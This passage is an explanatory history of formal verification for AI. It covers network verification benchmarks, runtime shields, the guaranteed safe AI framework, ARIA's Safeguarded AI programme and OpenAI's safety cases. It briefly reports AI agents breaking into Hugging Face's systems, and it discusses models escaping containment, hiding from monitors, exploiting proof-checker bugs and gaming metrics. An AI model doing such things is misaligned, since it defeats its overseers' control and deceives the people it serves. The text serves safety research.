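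The competition included 186 cases from the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, and one of these, PyRAT, proved 45 of the properties in under three seconds each. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property in its table. Faster hardware explains some of the speedup, but the methods have clearly improved too.

The overall success rate conceals large differences between benchmarks:

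| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | correct or consistent advice | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | same label after changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | same label after small changes to the image | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same label after small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
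| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label after very small changes to the image | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | same label after changes to the image | 36 of 45, all refuted |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGG-16 was by far the largest of these networks, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, were about 2,000 times smaller, but transformers are harder to bound because they multiply together quantities that each depend on the input. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers and labelled about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

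Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. The benchmark's designers had filtered out the images for which they could find counterexamples, and no competitor found any among the rest. A tool that answered "proved" every time would therefore also have received a perfect score. ACT was penalized for ten answers on other benchmarks, so its score here needs independent confirmation.

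The organisers awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. The designers of one benchmark had hidden counterexamples where the usual search methods would probably miss them, and even α,β-CROWN received one penalty there. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases and received no penalties on any benchmark. Its developers had produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. This is an impressive result for software written largely by AI, but nobody has proved that Vibecheck, or any of its main rivals, is free of bugs. In the long term, the organisers want to require verifiers to output a proof whenever they claim that a property holds, so that a much simpler program could check the proof.

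Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it with verification in mind, as Seshia and his colleagues had hoped. Networks trained this way are currently much less accurate. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the best networks for sorting small photographs into ten categories were right about 84 or 85 percent of the time, while ordinary networks exceed 95 percent. One of them labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66 percent that the label was correct and would stay the same if no pixel changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57 and 35 percent.

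Most properties proved about image classifiers apply only to particular test pictures. A proof that a network labels one photograph of a stop sign correctly, even if its pixels change slightly, does not cover photographs of other stop signs.

### Proving the surroundings safe

Katz and colleagues could prove that a network advised a turn when an aircraft was close, but not that the turn would prevent a collision. They hoped to combine their method with work by Platzer and others, who had identified situations in which following the advice in an ACAS X table was certain to avoid a collision. That work used *hybrid systems*, the kind of model KeYmaera X was built for.

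Another option is to leave the network unverified and prove that a component around it keeps the system safe. Elektra's safety bag had done this for a railway in the 1980s. Researchers who train controllers by trial and error often call such a component a *shield*, a runtime monitor that checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to a safety violation.

The water tank from the beginning of this history shows why this can work. The proof that the tank never overflows requires only that the valve is never open at level 4. Suppose a neural network controls the valve, but a shield closes it whenever the level reaches 4, regardless of what the network proposes. The same proof then applies to any network, including one that is badly trained or keeps learning after deployment.

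For a moving machine, the monitor has to look ahead. Take the car from the KeYmaera X example again, moving at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. A learned controller chooses what to do for the next half-second and proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The monitor calculates what would happen if it allowed this and then had to brake:

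- During the half-second, the car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres to stop.

The total is 54.35 metres, so if an obstacle is 52 metres away, the monitor blocks acceleration. The controller may still keep a steady speed, which requires only 50 metres. The monitor applies this test every half-second and brakes whenever no other permitted action remains, so the car can always stop in time.

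In 2018 Nathan Fulton and Platzer used this approach for a program that learned adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. They proved that a car restricted to certain actions would not hit the one ahead, and let the program learn which of these actions worked best. They also monitored whether the cars moved as their model predicted. When the cars did not, the proof no longer applied, and the program could try actions outside the permitted set. Trying such actions is sensible in a simulator, but on a real road an engineer would probably want the car to slow down and stop.

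Like Elektra's safety bag, these monitors need accurate information and a safe state to fall back on. If a camera and another neural network estimate the distance to an obstacle, an error of 20 metres can lead even a verified monitor to allow an unsafe action. A strict monitor may also intervene so often that the machine is hardly useful.

Sometimes engineers cannot find a simple formula like the one for stopping distance. Harper had looked for energy-like functions by hand to prove that his robots were stable. Researchers can now train a second network to act as such a function, then use a verifier to check that its value always decreases as the machine moves. The 2026 competition included 80 such cases for a small flying robot with four rotors. α,β-CROWN proved 68 and refuted the other 12. However, the benchmark's designers had replaced the equations for the robot's movement with another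 network that approximated them, to make the problem easier. The proofs cover the real robot only if the approximation is close enough.

### Language models

Engineers can define when two cars are too close, but no short formula defines a harmful answer from a chatbot. A company can still monitor the model with a filter. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that this does not help when anyone can download the model's weights, because users can remove the filter. They therefore want guarantees about the model itself.

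A benchmark in the 2026 competition came close to this. Its two tasks were recognising when people ask whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical questions. A language model first converted each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classified the result. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all of their numbers, and asked whether the small network would classify every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

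None of these proofs covered the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the box meant to contain it, and a counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any real sentence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) deals with a complete language model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,257. The property to be proved was that very slight changes to the numbers representing the input would not change the model's prediction. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified this property for 27 of 50 samples at one setting and 20 at a more cautious one.

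Replacing even one word would almost certainly change the numbers by much more than that. The certificates also appear to rest partly on experiment. The method multiplies its estimate of its approximation errors by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 produced some false certificates, so the researchers raised it to 2 and then found none in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence that the larger factor usually works, but it doesn't prove that it always does.

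Other researchers are looking for a more theoretical approach. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes to relate certain kinds of transformer to simpler abstract machines, whose abilities and limits mathematicians already understand well.

BEAVER can handle much larger models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, because it calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a single prompt has a certain property. The property can be anything that a program can check consistently, such as whether the answer contains somebody's email address.

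A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER explores the possible answers as a tree, always starting with the most likely unexplored branch. Suppose the prompt asks for a private address, and the model begins with "No" 70 percent of the time, "Sure" 20 percent of the time, and something else in the remaining 10 percent:

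1. At first BEAVER knows nothing about the complete answers. The probability of a safe answer is between 0 and 1.
2. It explores "No" and finds that the model then stops 90 percent of the time. This answer is safe and has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the probability of a safe answer is at least 0.63.
3. It explores "Sure" and finds that half the time the next token completes the address and the answer ends. This answer is unsafe and has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability of a safe answer is therefore at most 0.9.

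If the developers require at least 95 percent of answers to be safe, BEAVER can stop here and certify the prompt as risky. It needed only three runs of the model, and the result does not depend on random sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no other order of exploration can resolve every answer above a given probability with fewer runs.

BEAVER was used to test five models for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. It certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based method with the same budget. Wadhwa and colleagues then drew prompts at random from a collection of hostile instructions wrapped around the same request. For every model and task, they concluded with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the collection was risky.

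The clearest results for large language models are therefore proofs that they are unsafe. BEAVER can also certify a prompt as safe, but this is much harder when answers are long. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion, so BEAVER would have to explore an enormous number of such answers before the probabilities of the safe ones added up to 95 percent. Showing that a prompt is risky can be much quicker, because once an address has appeared, every continuation is unsafe.

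A certificate for one prompt also does not cover a differently worded request. The statistical results cover a collection of prompts, but they apply to users' prompts only if those resemble the ones in the collection. The guarantee also depends on the program that checks the answers. If that program looks for an "@" sign, a model that writes out "at" can reveal an email address and still pass. Correct behavior is easier to specify for code than for conversation, which is one reason some researchers have turned to proving properties of the programs that language models write.

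## The guaranteed safe AI programme, 2023 to 2026

Engineers can prove little about a large language model, but they may be able to prove things about a program the model has written. If somebody checks the program, the model itself need not be trustworthy. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a plan, based on this idea, for controlling AI more intelligent than people. Omohundro's earlier scaffolding strategy was vaguest about the most powerful systems, and the new plan gives more detail on how people might contain them.

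### Code that carries its own proof

The plan starts from *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula developed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it will satisfy a certain specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

Suppose the owner of a computer accepts programs from strangers, but wants to be sure that none of them reads memory outside a list of 100 numbers, stored as entries 0 to 99. A stranger sends a program that adds up the list, along with a proof that it reads only those entries. The program sets a counter i to 0, and as long as i is less than 100, it reads entry i and then adds 1 to i. The proof has two steps: i starts at 0 and only increases, and the program reads an entry only when i is less than 100. Every read therefore falls inside the list. The computer can check these steps without knowing who wrote the program. If somebody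 changes "less than 100" to "at most 100", the program will try to read entry 100, which does not exist. The old proof fails for the changed program, so the computer does not run it.

Necula's original applications concerned simple properties, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents a bioweapon. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. People would control the specification, with help from AI, and AI would do most of the rest.

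They also expect that the powerful programs people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they admit is controversial. Networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights a little at a time. Once a network has learned something, though, ordinary code might do the same job just as efficiently. A language model could write this code directly, or another AI could study the trained network and extract its algorithm, which is a goal of mechanistic interpretability. This may be the least certain part of the plan, because a network that has learned to sort numbers probably contains an algorithm worth extracting, but one that recognises faces may contain nothing much simpler than its weights.

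### Hardware that refuses to run anything else

Proof-carrying code protects only people who choose to require it, and a terrorist would not choose to. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want hardware that can't run a program without a valid proof. They call this *provably compliant hardware*. The rules it enforces are *provable contracts*, which can cover physical actions as well as programs. For example, a drone might be unable to take off without a proof that its flight is safe.

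They illustrate this with a group that wants to release a deadly virus. The group would need an AI to design the virus, chips to run the AI, a machine to make the DNA, and drones to spread the virus. Each would require its own proof of safety, so the group would have to get past every one of these checks. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the scheme first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them. They compare it to drug regulation, except that the hardware itself would enforce the rules.

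A determined attacker could still take a chip apart, so the devices would need sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys inside. The scheme also requires a global standard, and chips sold before the standard took effect would still run any code.

### Why an untrusted machine may look for the proof

Verification on this scale would need far more proofs than people could write. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose that AI write the proofs and a small trusted checker test each one. Finding a proof is harder than checking it. One checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has only 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

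A proof can be written as a string of binary digits, and each extra digit doubles the number of possible strings. A search for a 40-digit proof has about 1.1 trillion candidates. If the prover can guess a useful halfway point and prove each half separately, it has to search only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, or about 2.1 million. Guessing the halfway point takes most of the skill, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to help with it. The share of Metamath's theorems that automatic provers could prove had already risen from 56.5 percent in 2020 to 82.6 percent in 2022.

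The paper's subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find.

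This shows less than they need. A system can be safe even if nobody has found a proof, and the shortest proof may be too long to write down. A flaw can also be useless to an attacker. Nobody can prove that a lock with a 128-bit key will never open for a stranger, because a stranger might guess the key, but the chance of that is one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ per guess. People rely on such locks every day, and on the assumption that there is no fast way to calculate the key, which nobody has proved for most practical systems.

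### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) turned this and several related proposals into a general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as three researchers who had already worked on verifying AI, Stuart Russell, Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. The framework is less strict about the AI itself than Tegmark and Omohundro had been. The AI can remain an uninterpretable neural network as long as somebody can verify what it does or proposes to do.

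In the guaranteed safe AI programme, a guaranteed safe system has a quantitative guarantee that comes from three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* shows that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

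Suppose an AI manages a hospital's drug supplies. The hospital has 100 doses of a drug, and the AI proposes to postpone the next delivery until the end of day 7 so that the delivery can share a lorry with another order.

1. *World model.* The staff may use any number of doses up to 12 a day. Deliveries arrive on the planned day 99 percent of the time, one day late 0.95 percent of the time, and later than that 0.05 percent of the time.
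2. *Specification.* The chance of running out before the delivery arrives must be at most 0.1 percent.
3. *Verifier.* In the worst case, the staff use 84 doses by the end of day 7. If the lorry is a day late they use 96, which is still enough. If it is two days late they may need 108, and the hospital runs out. The chance of this is at most 0.05 percent, so the verifier approves the proposal.

If the AI had proposed day 8 instead, a one-day delay could have left the hospital short. The chance of that is 1 percent, ten times the limit, so the verifier would have rejected the proposal. In both cases the verifier can output its calculation as a certificate for another program to check.

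The world model gives probabilities for the lorry, because the hospital has records of past deliveries. It gives only a range for what the staff might do, and the guarantee has to hold for everything within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such ranges for human behaviour, because a model that predicted people accurately would have to be about as intelligent as they are.

If an epidemic raises demand to 20 doses a day, the calculation is still correct but no longer describes the hospital. The framework can allow for errors like this if somebody can estimate how likely they are. Suppose the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong on any given day. Over 1,000 days, the chance that it is right throughout is at least

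(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A system like this should therefore also have a monitor that detects when demand goes above 12 and switches to a cautious backup plan, such as ordering an emergency delivery. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same combination for self-driving cars.

### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table simplifies their descriptions. Each column has its own scale, so a level 3 world model can't be meaningfully compared with a level 3 verifier.

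| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | a learned source of causal models, tested against models that people have made | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written formal rules for a few simpler properties | random tests built from a template |
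| 4 | models with a proof that they are consistent with the laws of physics | formal rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | formal rules that AI has written and people have audited | the same, but also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
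| 7 | | everything that people might want, in every context | the same, but starting where problems are most likely |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The drug example would have a level 3 specification, a level 9 verifier and, if experts had audited it, a level 3 world model. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Most safety testing of language models falls well below this. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

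The top levels of the other two columns are much further away. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a ban on "harmful" advice would be very hard to formalise, and that a specification which works in ordinary conditions may fail once a capable AI optimises against it. This is one reason they require specifications that can be fully satisfied. An AI that only has to keep a hospital's risk of a shortage below 0.1 percent can stop once it meets that limit, whereas one that tries to make the risk as small as possible might buy up every dose in the country.

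Critics object that the world is too complicated to model. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models are possible. But a model good enough for the AI's one plan may not be good enough for a proof, which has to allow for everything else that might happen.

They also suggest starting with easier tasks. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens would need only a fairly simple specification and would be valuable now.

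### ARIA's attempt to build it

By the time the framework appeared, its lead author, David Dalrymple, was directing *Safeguarded AI*, a British programme to put it into practice. The money comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that pays for ambitious research. ARIA lists the programme's budget as £59 million on its website. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027.

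The original goal was to build what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks from other AI agents. ARIA hoped to show that such a system could do valuable work in areas like the electricity grid. Governments and companies might then agree that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

The programme had three technical areas, and only one kept its original purpose:

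| Original area | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | a common language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | ARIA expanded it and renamed it "Tooling" |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop AI that could use these tools | ARIA cancelled it in late 2025 and moved the money to tooling |
| Applications | safeguarded products for energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | ARIA dropped the second round of funding and switched the focus to cybersecurity |

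Dalrymple explained the first change in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to produce, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should stop the funding round immediately.

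In 2026 Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run it, took over as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann wrote that a second reason for changing course was that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also said that events had disproved the idea that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper is of limited use if people can use an equally powerful AI without going through it.

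The programme originally set out to put mathematical limits on what a powerful AI could do. It now mainly uses AI to prove that other things are safe, especially software that hostile people and machines might attack. That may well be a better use of the money, but the programme no longer tests the framework's central claim about controlling advanced AI.

### Teams and results so far

In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects within the tooling work, 15 active and seven closed. Their joint task is to define a language that can describe very different systems, including programs, physical machines and neural networks, and combine them in one model. Another group is building a database that can reject new entries that lack a valid proof, so that many AI agents can work on the same model without relying on each other's mistakes. Others work on how people can supervise all this, and ARIA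 funded six teams to study social questions, such as who should decide which risks are acceptable.

Most of the results ARIA has described are groundwork. For example, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work, and it is developing tools with industrial partners.

The cybersecurity work should produce clearer evidence. In May 2026, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" to build secure software with machine-checked proofs and one "red team" to attack it. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for the red team to attack it, and one to study the results and choose a harder target. One suggested target is SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. A single bug in SSH can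 expose millions of machines.

ARIA planned for the first teams to start on 1 September 2026. In early December, it was still promising to announce them "in the coming months" and was accepting further applications in quarterly batches.

### How much cheaper proof has become

The new plan depends on AI greatly reducing the work that proofs require. ARIA cites the earlier example of the seL4 operating system core, whose developers needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. A blue team will typically have two to four people. At seL4's rate, four people could verify about 160 lines in a six-week building period, which is hardly enough code to be worth attacking.

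The best direct evidence that AI can do better comes from a 2025 benchmark for "vericoding" by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA cites. It contains 12,504 formal specifications in three programming languages that support proof. For each one, a language model had to write a program that passed the verifier. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean. Part of the difference is probably that Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, while Lean usually needs more of them written out.

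These rates would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and models have improved since. But the benchmark tests separate tasks, and the difficulty of verifying a large system comes partly from how its components interact. ARIA itself says that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size. It also expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle, on average.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that it had not made public, many of them with proofs in Lean. It announced the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Experts may need months to find a subtle mistake in an ordinary manuscript. If a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, a computer can check the reasoning, and the experts only have to make sure that the formal statement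 means what the manuscript claims.

Dalrymple argued in his ARIA interview that a proof checker gives an AI better feedback than a set of tests, because a program can pass the tests by cheating but a proof has to cover every case. But the checker has to be sound, because an AI that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof will also exploit any bug that makes the checker accept a false one. For this reason, ARIA lists proof checkers among the software it wants blue teams to verify.

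### The specification is still somebody's job

The vericoding benchmark gave the models their specifications, so its results provide little evidence about whether AI can write good ones. Even simple specifications are easy to get wrong. For example, someone might require only that each number in a sorting program's output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and an automatic prover could easily prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

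A mathematician can usually spot a mistake like this, because the relevant terms have agreed definitions. Mistakes in security specifications are harder to spot, even when the specification looks obvious. Tegmark and Omohundro say that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a system that met this specification would still admit a thief with a stolen password. They also mention that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. Even a lock verified to open only with the correct code would not have kept out someone who guessed it.

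ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't involve tricking people, exploiting badly configured systems or tampering with suppliers. If that is right, flawless proofs for all the world's software would leave 60 to 70 percent of the cost untouched, although defenders could then concentrate on the attacks that cause it.

ARIA has a red team partly because of these gaps. It will look for attacks that the specification failed to rule out, which no proof checker can do. But red-teaming is a form of testing, so it may miss some attacks too. As machines take over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. He wants tools that help people examine them, for instance by showing surprising cases that a specification would allow.

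### Safety cases for training

Companies that train the largest models have so far chosen a different approach, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and John Fox and Richard Thomson recommended them for the riskier medical programs in 2003.

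In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper said that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

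The guidelines cover three kinds of protection, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, contain it in a secure environment, and monitor it with a system that can pause the run automatically. They should also keep records that nobody can alter. The guidelines do not cover what happens once people start to use the model. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release.

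One great advantage of this approach over guaranteed safe AI is that OpenAI can apply it to the models it is training now. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases, and accept that some of the evidence may come from experiments, but they want a case to end in a number. OpenAI, in its guidelines, asks for evidence that the protections are sufficient, which leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. OpenAI has strong models attack its containment system to find weaknesses, which is probably around level 4 on the verifier scale.

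OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose a model escapes its container in 1 percent of its attempts, and the monitor misses 1 percent of bad actions. If these failures are independent, the model escapes unnoticed once in 10,000 attempts. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor misses half of the successful escapes, the model escapes unnoticed once in 200 attempts, or 50 times as often. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

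Proof could strengthen some of these layers. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and "no message leaves this cluster" is far easier to specify than "the model is harmless". ARIA wants blue teams to verify isolation boundaries of this kind, along with the software that runs AI models. A verified boundary would give a safety case at least one premise that did not depend on how capable the model was, provided that the hardware worked and no person carried messages out. It would help much less after release, when the model needs internet access to do its job.

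## What proofs about AI cannot cover

Sealing off a computer cluster is a fairly modest use of proof, and critics doubt that proof can do much more for AI safety. Some argue from the theory of computation that verifying an advanced AI is impossible. Others accept that proofs about AI systems are possible, but doubt that anyone can define harm precisely enough, or describe the world accurately enough, for the proofs to mean much.

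### No method works for every program

The argument from computation rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of a program's behavior, such as "it never outputs a negative number", but not properties of its text, such as "it has fewer than a hundred lines". If some programs have a given behavioral property and others don't, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

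The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a method existed, someone could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program, works out whether that program stops when it reads its own text, and then does the opposite. D would then stop when reading its own text exactly when it runs forever on that text. This is a contradiction, so the method cannot exist.

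Now take the property "never performs the harmful action", where the action is opening a valve that releases poisonous gas. Suppose somebody has a checker that can decide this for every program. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, they write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, without access to the valve.
2. Open the valve.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops. Checking it would therefore show whether T stops on I, for any program T and any input I, and Turing had proved that no general method can do this.

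In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this argument to AI. They reasoned that containing a superintelligence requires one procedure that decides whether running a program would harm humans and another that blocks the program if it would. No procedure can decide this for every program, so they concluded that containment is impossible. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program and that at least one of its available operations harms people.

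They added that even tiny programs can be hard to analyze. Among programs of a given size that eventually stop, a "busy beaver" is the one that leaves the most marks on its tape. The best five-state candidate known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 there were about 40 other five-state programs that nobody could prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. There is still no general method for deciding whether a program stops, but the collaboration did not need one to settle every five-state program.

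Roman Yampolskiy has made the broadest claims of this kind. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that the AI control problem has no solution, and that people can at best hope for safer AI, not completely safe AI. His main concern is the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also puts the burden of proof on those who think AI can be controlled. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, he says, and nobody has done this for AI control.

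Earlier, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, had proposed a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system eventually fails. This is a generalisation from picked locks, prison escapes and forged signatures, not a theorem in the usual sense. It may well be true, but its importance depends on how long "eventually" is. A safeguard with a one in a million chance of failing each year will fail at some point, but it has a 99 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Yampolskiy would presumably answer that nobody could demonstrate such a low rate for a safeguard around a superintelligence, and that we might not recover from a single failure. On this view, the real worry is the lack of evidence that a safeguard is reliable, which would remain even if Rice's theorem were false.

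### Running only what has a proof

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives the right answer, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". A computer that runs only proof-carrying code treats "don't know" as "no", so it never runs a program that nobody can prove safe. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof by Alfonseca and his colleagues works "only for arbitrary programs". In 2022, Yampolskiy gave a tic-tac-toe program as an example of an AI that people can verify completely.

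Alfonseca and colleagues had considered and rejected this reply. In their view, formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input.

But a program that can run anything may still have properties that are easy to prove. Without its second step, the program above can still run any T, and there is still no general way to tell whether it will stop, but it clearly never opens the valve. The shield around the water tank worked the same way, since the proof applied to any controller inside it. The problem arises when an arbitrary program controls whether the harmful action happens, and designers can often avoid this.

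The restriction has a price, because a checker that insists on proof must reject some safe programs. Suppose that every safe program had a proof. To decide whether a program ever opens the valve, somebody could search through all possible proofs that it does not, and meanwhile run the program to see whether it does. One of the two would eventually give an answer, so together they would form the checker that cannot exist. Some safe programs therefore have no proof, however good the prover. (Strictly, all this applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real one has finitely many states to search, but a single gigabyte of memory has so many that their number has about 2.4 billion digits.)

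How much the excluded programs matter depends on the property. A memory limit excludes almost none, because an operating system can enforce it on any program. Programmers already accept compilers that reject some harmless programs, and they rewrite those programs. But a requirement to never give harmful advice, even if somebody could define it, would probably exclude every chatbot that people now use. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds supported using AI to write verified software, but said that doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

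Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem and conclude that developers should build an AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, rather than train an arbitrary model and check it afterwards. They also want a guarantee that the AI always halts. That would make some questions decidable, since a checker can run the program to the end if the maximum number of steps is known. But a program can do a lot of damage before it halts. The developers would also have to prove that combining safe operations keeps them safe. A robot, for example, can become unstable when it switches between two modules that are each stable.

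*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes another impossibility argument, again using Rice's theorem, together with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that complete control is unattainable, where complete control means that people can fully predict what an AI does and that it meets every safety requirement. Safety does not require full prediction. For example, programmers can prove that a strong chess program never makes an illegal move, even though nobody can predict every move it makes.

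### Harm has no agreed definition

The rules of chess define which moves are illegal, but for most of what people fear from AI, somebody would first have to write the rules. The RED project called this problem consequential safety.

The simplest formal definition of harm is that an action harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose one AI cuts off a hospital's electricity, and a second AI would have done the same a moment later. The patients would have been no better off without the first AI, so by this definition it did no harm. Researchers have proposed more careful definitions that try to deal with such cases. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss one, but concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

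They consider several ways around this, but none is very satisfactory for a chatbot. Developers could require that it never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints. This might work well until the AI started trying to keep the number down. A medical chatbot could do that for a while by telling seriously ill people that they were fine. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

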